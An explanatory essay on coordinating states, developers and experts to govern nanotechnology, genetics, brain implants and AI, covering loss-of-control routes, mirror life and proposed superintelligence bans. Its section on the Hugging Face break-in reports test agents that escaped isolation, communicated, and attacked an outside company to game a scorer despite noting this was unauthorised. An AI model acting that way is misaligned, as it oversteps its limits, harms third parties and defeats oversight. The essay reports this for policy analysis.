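# Coordinating states, developers and experts to keep transformative technologies under control

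## Four technologies and what losing control of them would mean

A transformative technology can change how a whole society lives, produces or fights, as the steam engine and nuclear fission did. Since the 1980s, scientists, officials and some of the people who build the machines have worried about four newer candidates: nanotechnology, genetics, brain-machine interfaces and artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that someone will develop each technology faster than anyone learns to contain its harmful effects, and that no single government, company or scientific community could prevent this by its own caution. Governing these technologies is therefore largely a matter of coordinating parties with different interests, some of them bitter rivals, who would have to accept limits that none of them would accept alone. People disagree about whether these parties can or should do so.

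### What exists and what does not

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from assuming that a hypothetical version of a technology is already available, or that the current version could not lead to anything further.

Nanotechnology is the making and handling of matter at the scale of molecules. Bainbridge and Roco, of the US National Science Foundation, give the usual range as 1 to 100 nanometres in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006); a DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide. Industry was already working at this scale twenty years ago, on the thin layers of computer chips and on particles that carry drugs. Nanomaterials are now found in ordinary products, including sunscreens and mRNA vaccines, and the chief worry is that some may be toxic. Molecular manufacturing, an idea that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*,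 would use programmable machines of molecular size to build products atom by atom. The machines could also build copies of themselves. Nobody has made such a machine, and some chemists doubt that anyone can.

Genetics here covers the reading, changing and writing of DNA. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), a survey by the university's scientists and engineers, puts biotechnology at about 5 per cent of the US economy, with a doubling time of about seven years. Machines that write DNA to order are standard equipment. Gene therapy alters cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Britain's regulator approved the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2023. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls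 whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Synthetic biology redesigns organisms. Scientists have made bacteria with laboratory-made genomes since 2010, though these genomes closely followed natural ones. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, is still hypothetical, and many biologists do not want anyone to create it.

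A brain-machine interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, stimulates it, or both. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, a news item from the Society for Neuroscience, describes the first such implant to reach the public market, in China. It helps people grasp objects again and is available only to patients aged 18 to 60 with partial paralysis from a neck injury. Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known U.S. company in the field, announced in November 2026 that regulators had allowed its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people had taken part in its earlier work, but Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the implant remains investigational.

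Enhancing healthy people is still a prospect. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists direct brain-to-brain communication and the rapid learning of new skills among the possibilities. It also warns that the line between medical use and augmentation would rest on value judgments. An implant that lets a paralysed woman type as fast as her colleagues is plainly medical. If a later software update lets her type twice as fast as they do, the same implant might count as augmentation, even though she has had no further surgery.

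Artificial intelligence is the ability of computers to perform functions that people associate with the human brain. The most capable general-purpose systems at any time are called frontier AI, and training and running them takes large amounts of compute (chips and computing time). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, estimated in February that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. Developers increasingly run these systems as agents, which work through a task over many steps, executing programs and using websites with little supervision. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a still hypothetical system that would be far better than people at practically every intellectual task. The word is now used more loosely too, and VOA reports that Washington calls its new talks with Beijing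 a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where most people would say AI.

All four technologies are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve beneficial and harmful ends. A DNA synthesiser can supply a vaccine laboratory or someone assembling a virus, and a program that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Governments can seldom prevent the harmful use by banning the tool, because a ban would also block the beneficial use. Kavanagh (2019) observes in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* that dual use makes such technologies much harder to manage.

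### Five ways to lose control

Engineers in different fields mean different things by loss of control. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that a chain reaction has run away, as at Chernobyl. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, collected such uses and found no agreed definition even within AI. Definitions differ partly on whether control can be regained. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says control is lost when AI systems operate outside it "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition, under which it is enough that humans lose the ability "to reliably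 direct, modify, or shut down a model".

A definition of losing control that fits all four technologies has to cover effects as well as machines. Control is lost when nobody can any longer stop, reverse or contain a technology's harmful effects. A technology can do a lot of harm without reaching that point. Stix and colleagues grade AI scenarios by how many people they hurt, how badly, and how hard the damage is to interrupt. A "deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

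The oldest fear is that a technology will escape and replicate itself. A chemical spill thins out over time, but an engineered microbe that survives outside the laboratory can multiply without human help. This danger comes mainly from synthetic biology. Molecular manufacturing would share it if the proposed machines could copy themselves in the open, though it is far from clear that they could. An AI system would also share it if it could copy itself onto computers that its developer does not run.

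People can also lose control of a capability as it spreads to many users, even without an accident. Once a laboratory has published the genome of a dangerous virus, or a company has released a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system), nobody can recall the copies. Each additional user adds a small chance of misuse. This applies most to genetics and AI, and would apply to molecular manufacturing if it worked.

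Heritable change is slower. An edited embryo grows up and has children, and a harmful side effect may not appear until the edit has reached a third generation. Genetics is the only one of the four technologies that works this way. A mistake in one family is a tragedy for that family, but it is far from a loss of control over the technology. That would take wide use of germline editing, or the release of altered wild animals or plants that breed freely.

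Of the four technologies, only AI could produce a system that acts against its operators' instructions. A virus, for example, is not given instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* distinguishes cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them from cases in which people passively give up control. It finds evidence that current systems use limited abilities to undermine these measures in certain scenarios, but no evidence that they could cause a full loss of control.

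The last way to lose control is to give it away passively, by becoming dependent on a technology in a way that cannot be undone. If hospitals, banks and ministries hand their decisions to AI systems and dismiss the staff who used to make them, those systems may become impossible to switch off, even if each works exactly as its makers intended. Implants create a smaller and more intimate dependence, because a patient whose supplier goes bankrupt cannot simply change brands. An earlier technology assessment by GAO (2024) listed long-term support for people with implanted devices as one of the unsettled questions.

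Today's nanomaterials don't fit any of these routes well. A toxic particle that lingers in soil or lungs is a serious pollution problem, but one familiar to regulators.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a system did act against its operators' instructions, on a scale that surprised them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without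 any human telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that an error in the test made impossible. They began looking for a way to pass anyway, and Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI adds that the agents were trying to satisfy a check that its version of the test did not contain. In some of the reasoning logged during the attack, agents noted that breaking into an outside company was probably unauthorised, but they went ahead anyway.

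The attack died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant.

People regained control, so the episode does not meet the Singapore definition, and on the scale of Stix and colleagues it looks like a deviation. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs. The evidence has limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. The three spent six days at OpenAI, worked from records it supplied, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents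 that they describe as often unreliable. They could not vouch for OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. But the central finding, that hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, is based on the agents' own messages and logged reasoning.

### Why one careful actor is not enough

Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though it had no part in designing the test. Such harm also crosses borders. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A virus likewise spreads through people who have never heard of the laboratory it came from.

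This separation between those who take a risk and those who bear it produces a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that ten laboratories each run a 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is

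1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If one laboratory eliminates its own risk, the chance of disaster falls to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. That laboratory bears all the expense and delay, while the whole world shares an improvement of less than two percentage points. If instead one of the original ten grows careless and runs a 20 per cent risk, the chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent, even though the other nine are as careful as before. Real risks are not independent, since laboratories copy each other's methods and mistakes, but this imbalance does not depend on assuming that they are.

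The careless party may have good intentions. Suppose twenty research groups could each publish a method for making a virus more contagious, and all honestly try to weigh the benefit against the danger. The method becomes public if even one group decides to publish it. The outcome therefore depends on whichever group most underestimates the danger, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Competition makes this worse when being first brings an advantage, as models of technological races try to show.

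Kavanagh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, concludes that uncoordinated national rules will probably be ineffective. This seems right for engineered microbes and widely copied AI models. It is much less convincing for a medical implant, whose risks fall mostly on the person who has it, or for a toxic coating, which a single country can regulate on goods sold in its own shops. How much coordination a technology needs depends on which of the five routes is open, so applications within the same field may need very different amounts.

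### How the fields feed one another

Transformative technologies are harder to control because they overlap. Bainbridge and Roco argued in the early 2000s that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging into one field, "nano-bio-info-cogno". They reasoned that DNA, the working parts of a computer chip and the gap between two nerve cells all have nanoscale structure, so tools from one field can be used in another. They were optimistic about the merger and thought that without it, humanity would struggle to avoid conflicts over scarce resources.

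The prediction that technologies would converge has held up better than the expectation that nanotechnology would be at the centre. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review still describes technologies as "driving each other", but the one it compares to electricity is AI. In biology, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence, a job that could take a laboratory months or years. General-purpose models now help with much other scientific work, and this help is also dual use. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Investment also links the fields. OpenAI is among the investors who put $252 million into Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam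 Altman, co-founded to build an ultrasound-based brain interface, according to Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race*.

Convergence means that progress in one field can undermine a limit in another. For example, a university biosafety committee can refuse an experiment, but it has no say over a software company whose model explains to outsiders how to do it.

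### States, developers and experts

Three groups would have to coordinate, and each has something the others lack. States can make law, punish those who break it and send inspectors onto private premises. But they often lack knowledge, because most of the innovation takes place outside government and moves faster than officials can follow, as Kavanagh notes.

Developers, meaning companies and laboratories, have the knowledge and control access to the systems. They can also hold back a product long before a law requires it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are still voluntary, and a company that restrains itself may lose customers to one that does not.

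Experts outside the companies can assess a danger without having a product to sell, and professional communities can set norms, so that a scientist who ignores those norms loses standing among colleagues. But these experts and communities cannot force anyone to act. The METR and Redwood investigators had access to OpenAI because the company invited them, and the terms of the visit allowed it to remove any non-public information from their report.

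The planned US-Chinese channel for warnings about AI incidents shows how states, developers and experts depend on each other. The channel would be of little use if neither government knew what had happened in its own country's data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff.

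The available instruments differ mainly in whom they bind. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law, and it usually binds companies only once those states have turned it into national law. National law binds people and firms within a state's jurisdiction, and courts enforce it. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes that set expectations but cannot be enforced directly by courts or states. Certification schemes and labels often work this way. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. States can write one into a treaty or a statute, and scientists or companies can promise one another to stop.

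## The view that some research should be given up

Treaties, laws and professional norms mostly limit how people use technologies that already exist. Some people argue that for a few technologies this would be too late, and that nobody should develop them. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology or pursue a line of research. It can be permanent or last until somebody shows that the danger has gone.

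### Joy's argument

The best-known plea for relinquishment is *Why the future doesn't need us*, which Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published in the magazine Wired in April 2000. Joy wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and counted intelligent machines as part of robotics. He was most alarmed by self-replication in all three fields, writing that a bomb goes off once but "one bot can become many".

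Joy also thought that these technologies would require little except knowledge. An atomic bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are rare and which inspectors can look for, whereas anyone can copy the design of a virus. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give small groups and even individuals the power to kill millions.

If Joy was right, the usual controls fail. Officials cannot stop a weapon by rationing a rare material if it needs none, or by watching for large factories if a college laboratory is enough. They also cannot wait for the first misuse, because something that copies itself may keep spreading after its maker is imprisoned. That leaves only the research itself to control, so Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

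Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had suggested a shield of protective nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. He thought defences against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats themselves.

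Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. In his account, the United States saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so it would be safer not to develop them. States later wrote the same restraint into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be even harder to police, because companies rather than government laboratories were developing the new technologies and would resist inspectors.

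Some of Bill Joy's forecasts were poor. He thought the breakthrough to molecular manufacturing would probably come within twenty years, and it has not come in twenty-six. He had changed his mind about nanotechnology after a physicist told him that circuits built from single molecules were now practical. He expected these circuits to become enormously lucrative within the decade, but they did not. He also never listed the research he wanted people to stop. A government that had acted on his essay in 2000 might well have closed laboratories working on drug-carrying particles to prevent molecular manufacturing.

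### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that they disagreed over how much to give up. Kurzweil opposed renouncing all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski demanded, or a whole field such as nanotechnology, but he accepted giving up a few specific things within a field.

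Ray Kurzweil argued that a government could not shut down nanotechnology as a field, because miniaturisation leads to it and hundreds of separate projects are moving towards it in small steps that are harmless in themselves. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told the US Congress that stopping them all would mean stopping nearly all technology, which would require a totalitarian system. Under anything less, the work would continue underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would gain a monopoly on the expertise. The philosopher Max More criticised relinquishment more harshly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calling it a fantasy worthy of 1960s hippies and saying that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

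Kurzweil would accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which machines must fetch their replication instructions from a secure central server, so that copying stops if the server stops sending them. He wrote in a letter to Wired that such limits would not solve the problem but would give people more time to develop defences.

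Kurzweil had some faith in those defences because antivirus software had kept up with computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

Joy's side has a good answer to this comparison. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can send one to every human body, let alone every tree. Kurzweil conceded that Merkle's server is impossible in biology, because living cells carry their own instructions. His claim that a ban would drive research underground also applies to fewer cases than he suggested. A hidden group can run a bakery-sized operation with published methods, but it probably cannot carry out twenty years of basic research that universities have decided not to do. Driving a technology underground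 is therefore a serious danger once the basic research is done, but a much smaller one if that research has not begun.

Kurzweil was more convincing when he argued that giving up these technologies would require totalitarian control. Joy wanted inspections on an "unprecedented scale", and nanotechnology research is so scattered that it is hard to see what would limit them.

Kurzweil and Joy later agreed on a limit. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people, and the government put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They did not object to studying the virus, but proposed that scientists publish only particular insights, such as which mutation made it so virulent, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who could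 give security assurances. They compared their demand to gathering horses back into the barn, since the genome was already public.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the fullest current example of scientists trying to stop a line of research before it causes harm. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they come in two mirror-image forms which, like left and right hands, cannot be rotated to match. All known life builds DNA from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. A laboratory might be able to make one, but evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

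In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life. Their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal Science, supported by a 299-page technical report. Some of them had hoped for years to create such an organism, and the paper's first author, the biologist Kate Adamala, had herself worked on mirror cells. This gives the warning some weight, since these scientists were arguing against their own research plans.

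Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because much of the immune system depends on recognising molecules by their shape, as a glove fits only one hand. Defensive cells normally recognise molecules on an invading bacterium, cut its proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other cells, which then help to produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria enter the body all the time through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them away. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would enter the same way and multiply unchecked. Plants and animals rely on similar recognition by shape, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

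Outdoors, the bacterium would also escape many of the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. The viruses that kill them could not infect it, many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on it. Food would be harder to find, because many nutrients are chiral too and would have the wrong handedness, but some have no handedness. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* grows well on these in the laboratory, so a mirror version should do the same, and Adamala and colleagues judge that nature contains enough of them.

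They have little confidence in safeguards. A scientist could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But the bacterium might evolve out of that dependence, and someone else could remove the dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could spread them through forests and oceans. The technical report, as Hanks quotes it in The Debrief, says that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

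Estimates of how far off this is rest on judgment. The Science article says "at least a decade", given large investments and major technical advances. Two of its authors, writing in Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November by the research institute RAND, gives the same range. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the immunologist Matthew Nicotra worked on both the Science article and the RAND guide. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA. Other groups are learning to assemble working cells from non-living parts, and a method that works with ordinary parts should also work with mirror ones. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario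 Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that AI systems more capable than today's could considerably shorten the timeline.

### Acting before the first success

Regulators usually prefer to permit a technology on a small scale, watch for harm and tighten the rules if they find any. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach, which it calls adaptive governance, would offer little protection against mirror life. There may be few reliable warning signs, and the first successful experiment might make containment impossible, so regulators might learn of the danger too late to act on it.

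The claim about warning signs is only half right, because although scientists would get little warning of harm, they should get plenty of warning that someone is close to building a mirror cell. Adamala told Scientific American in 2024 that she could list the steps needed before anyone can build one. Regulators could track progress through those steps, provided that the researchers taking them publish their results.

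RAND's advice to the US government follows from the belief that a mirror organism would endanger everyone, no matter who made it. Kalra and colleagues want the government to work with China from the start, since an alliance without China might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also advise the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. That promise makes sense if mirror bacteria are useless as weapons because they would also kill the attacker's own crops and citizens, though a similar promise would be reckless in most arms races. The researchers worry that some government might still see mirror bacteria as usable weapons, or that a scientist might reject the warnings.

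Official bodies have responded quickly, given that the danger from mirror organisms is still hypothetical. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board recommended a global forum to prepare rules, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that gives organisms more harmful abilities) and barred federal funding for it. There is no binding worldwide ban, and many of these restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

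### Mirror molecules and mirror cells

Almost everyone in this debate wants research on mirror molecules to continue. Enzymes in the body break these molecules down slowly, so they can be used in long-lasting drugs. Etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Adamala and colleagues ask for no new restrictions on this research or on most work with synthetic cells. But they would stop the production of a complete set of mirror genes, or of a set of mirror proteins large enough to start a cell, and they want governments to consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components.

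The sociologist John Evans and four colleagues, two of whom had signed the Science article, proposed a series of points at which researchers would have to stop and deliberate before going on. A RAND physicist replied in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a 2025 exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, that anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe will ignore this procedure. Such people cannot do the long and expensive basic research by themselves, the physicist argued, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". Permitted research would therefore have to stop so far short of a mirror cell that no rogue group could do the remaining work alone, and this might rule out some useful research.

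Researchers and officials took up the same dispute at a conference in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. Its co-hosts at the National University of Singapore write in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) that scientists have reached no consensus on how far short of creating mirror life the red line should be. They prefer scrutiny that increases as a project brings the necessary parts together. This is sensible for honest laboratories, but it doesn't answer the RAND objection, since each approved step would still be published in a journal. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare for regulation of the key enabling technologies. Starting this way at least gives researchers time to identify those technologies.

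Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told the New York Times in 2024 that a ban would be like outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, warned in Nature in 2025 against letting fear of mirror organisms stop research on mirror molecules. Even Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the Science article, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk.

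That uncertainty will remain, because although scientists can and should test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, they cannot learn how a mirror bacterium would fare in a forest without making one. Ellington's comparison also leaves out what the world would lose from a ban. A ban on transistors would have deprived it of most modern electronics, while a ban on mirror bacteria would rule out one possible way of manufacturing molecules that chemists can make by other means. The case for not making mirror bacteria is strong even if the chance of disaster is quite low, provided that the ban is not gradually extended to mirror molecules.

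### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement does not call for an end to AI in general, and it is positive about AI tools for health and prosperity. But it does not specify at what point a system becomes too capable to build, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

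A draft treaty published the next month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), fills in many of the details. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The halt would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

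The proposed limits on computing are strict. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴. But a fixed ceiling becomes less strict as researchers find ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2⁵ × 10²⁴, or 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

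The draft agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check, because a limit on equipment alone would not last. This is the clearest case of the limit on knowledge that Joy proposed, and the part of the draft most open to Kurzweil's objection. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but a better training method may begin as a page of algebra, and the same method might also improve a program that reads X-rays. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

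Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence reason much as Kalra and colleagues do about mirror life. If the first superintelligent system could resist every attempt to switch it off, there would be no chance to try again. Superintelligence is harder to define than mirror life, because AI systems become more capable by degrees, whereas a mirror cell either divides or doesn't. An AI system may be far better than people at programming long before it is better at everything.

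### Whether a ban can only delay

One objection to any permanent ban is that someone will eventually develop what others have given up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom設 out the reasoning in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

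A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a ban, it survives thirty years with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, and a century with a probability of 37 per cent. Over a long enough time its chances fall to nothing. If the yearly chance is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the probability that nobody ever breaks the ban is

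(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

The chance that a technology is never developed stays above zero only if the yearly chances of someone developing it shrink fast enough for their sum to remain finite. Usually the yearly chances grow instead, because equipment becomes cheaper and neighbouring fields supply the missing knowledge and tools.

The conjecture weakens the case for relinquishment less than it first appears to. It sets no date, so no historical record could refute it, and a delay of eighty years would matter a great deal to the people alive during that time. Both superintelligence proposals ask for a delay rather than a permanent ban, since each names conditions for ending the prohibition. Bostrom has stressed that it matters when a technology arrives and in what circumstances, even if its arrival is certain.

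His wording is also compatible with a lasting ban on mirror bacteria. The conjecture is about capabilities, and the useful capability here is manufacturing mirror molecules, which people can do without ever making a mirror cell. The conjecture could therefore be true even if nobody ever built a mirror cell, unless the power to ruin the biosphere also counts as an important capability, as it might to a sufficiently disturbed person.

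### When giving up looks strongest

A ban is more likely to fail when more people are able to break it. Suppose five laboratories can build a forbidden thing, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that the ban fails within a year is then about 1 per cent. If five hundred laboratories can build it, that chance rises to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. So the best time to give something up is before anyone knows how to do it. By this measure mirror life is a good candidate and germline editing a poor one, since He Jiankui edited embryos with a tool that many laboratories own.

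People are also more likely to obey a ban when they lose little by doing so. No company depends on mirror bacteria, and no patients are waiting for them. But developers of superintelligence expect immense profits, and its admirers expect it to cure most diseases. Those hopes may be exaggerated, but they give governments and investors a strong reason to break a ban.

The line between permitted and forbidden research must also be clear enough that people can tell when someone has crossed it, and it must leave most useful work permitted. The Foresight guideline does this fairly well for molecular manufacturing, because it forbids machines that copy themselves in nature and leaves the rest of nanotechnology alone. For mirror life, the endpoint is obvious, but people disagree about which of the research leading to it should be forbidden. For superintelligence, the clearest line anyone has proposed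 is an amount of computing. Inspectors can measure that, but it is an indirect measure of what people fear, and it gets less accurate every year.

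## The view that the order of developments should be steered

A ban that eventually fails can still do a lot of good if people use the extra years to prepare. Supporters of differential technology development want governments and research funders to plan for this by delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Many of them suspect that any useful technology will be developed sooner or later, so they focus on the order in which technologies arrive.

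### Bostrom's proposal and its successors

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, coined the term "differential technological development" for influencing how fast different technologies develop and in which sequence. He proposed this because some technologies would need a watertight ban, which he thought extremely difficult. Bans often work well enough despite some violations. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few firms go on selling ozone-destroying chemicals illegally. But a single violation could be fatal if it released a machine that copies itself in the wild. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences deployed before many independent powers could attack. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

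Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea mainly to AI and separated two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. For example, the risk of an asteroid strike builds up until people can deflect asteroids. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, and doesn't grow merely because the transition is delayed. Much of the disagreement about the best order is over which kind of risk is larger, because state risks are a reason to hurry towards whatever would end them, while step risks are a reason to prepare first.

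In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for ordinary research policy. They distinguish technologies that increase risk, such as methods for making a dangerous virus more contagious, from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology's effects without changing it, as vaccines do. Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as did the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants. The paper presents this approach as one of several aids to decision-making. A journal published it in 2024 under the milder title *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

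### A gap of five years

An invented example shows what changing the order can achieve. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in 2030 and the protection against it in 2035, and that each year in between brings a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster before the protection arrives is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If the gap were two years, the chance would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. Governments could shorten the gap by delaying the dangerous technology until 2033 or by bringing the protection forward to 2032, and either would reduce this risk equally. But a delay postpones any benefits of the dangerous technology, and it fails if one capable country refuses to take part, whereas a single country can speed up a vaccine by itself.

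Slowing all research equally would raise the chance of disaster. At half speed, the five-year gap would become ten years and the chance would rise to 18 per cent. At double speed, the gap would shrink to two and a half years and the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. This is a serious argument for faster science, but it assumes that the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent even if people rush.

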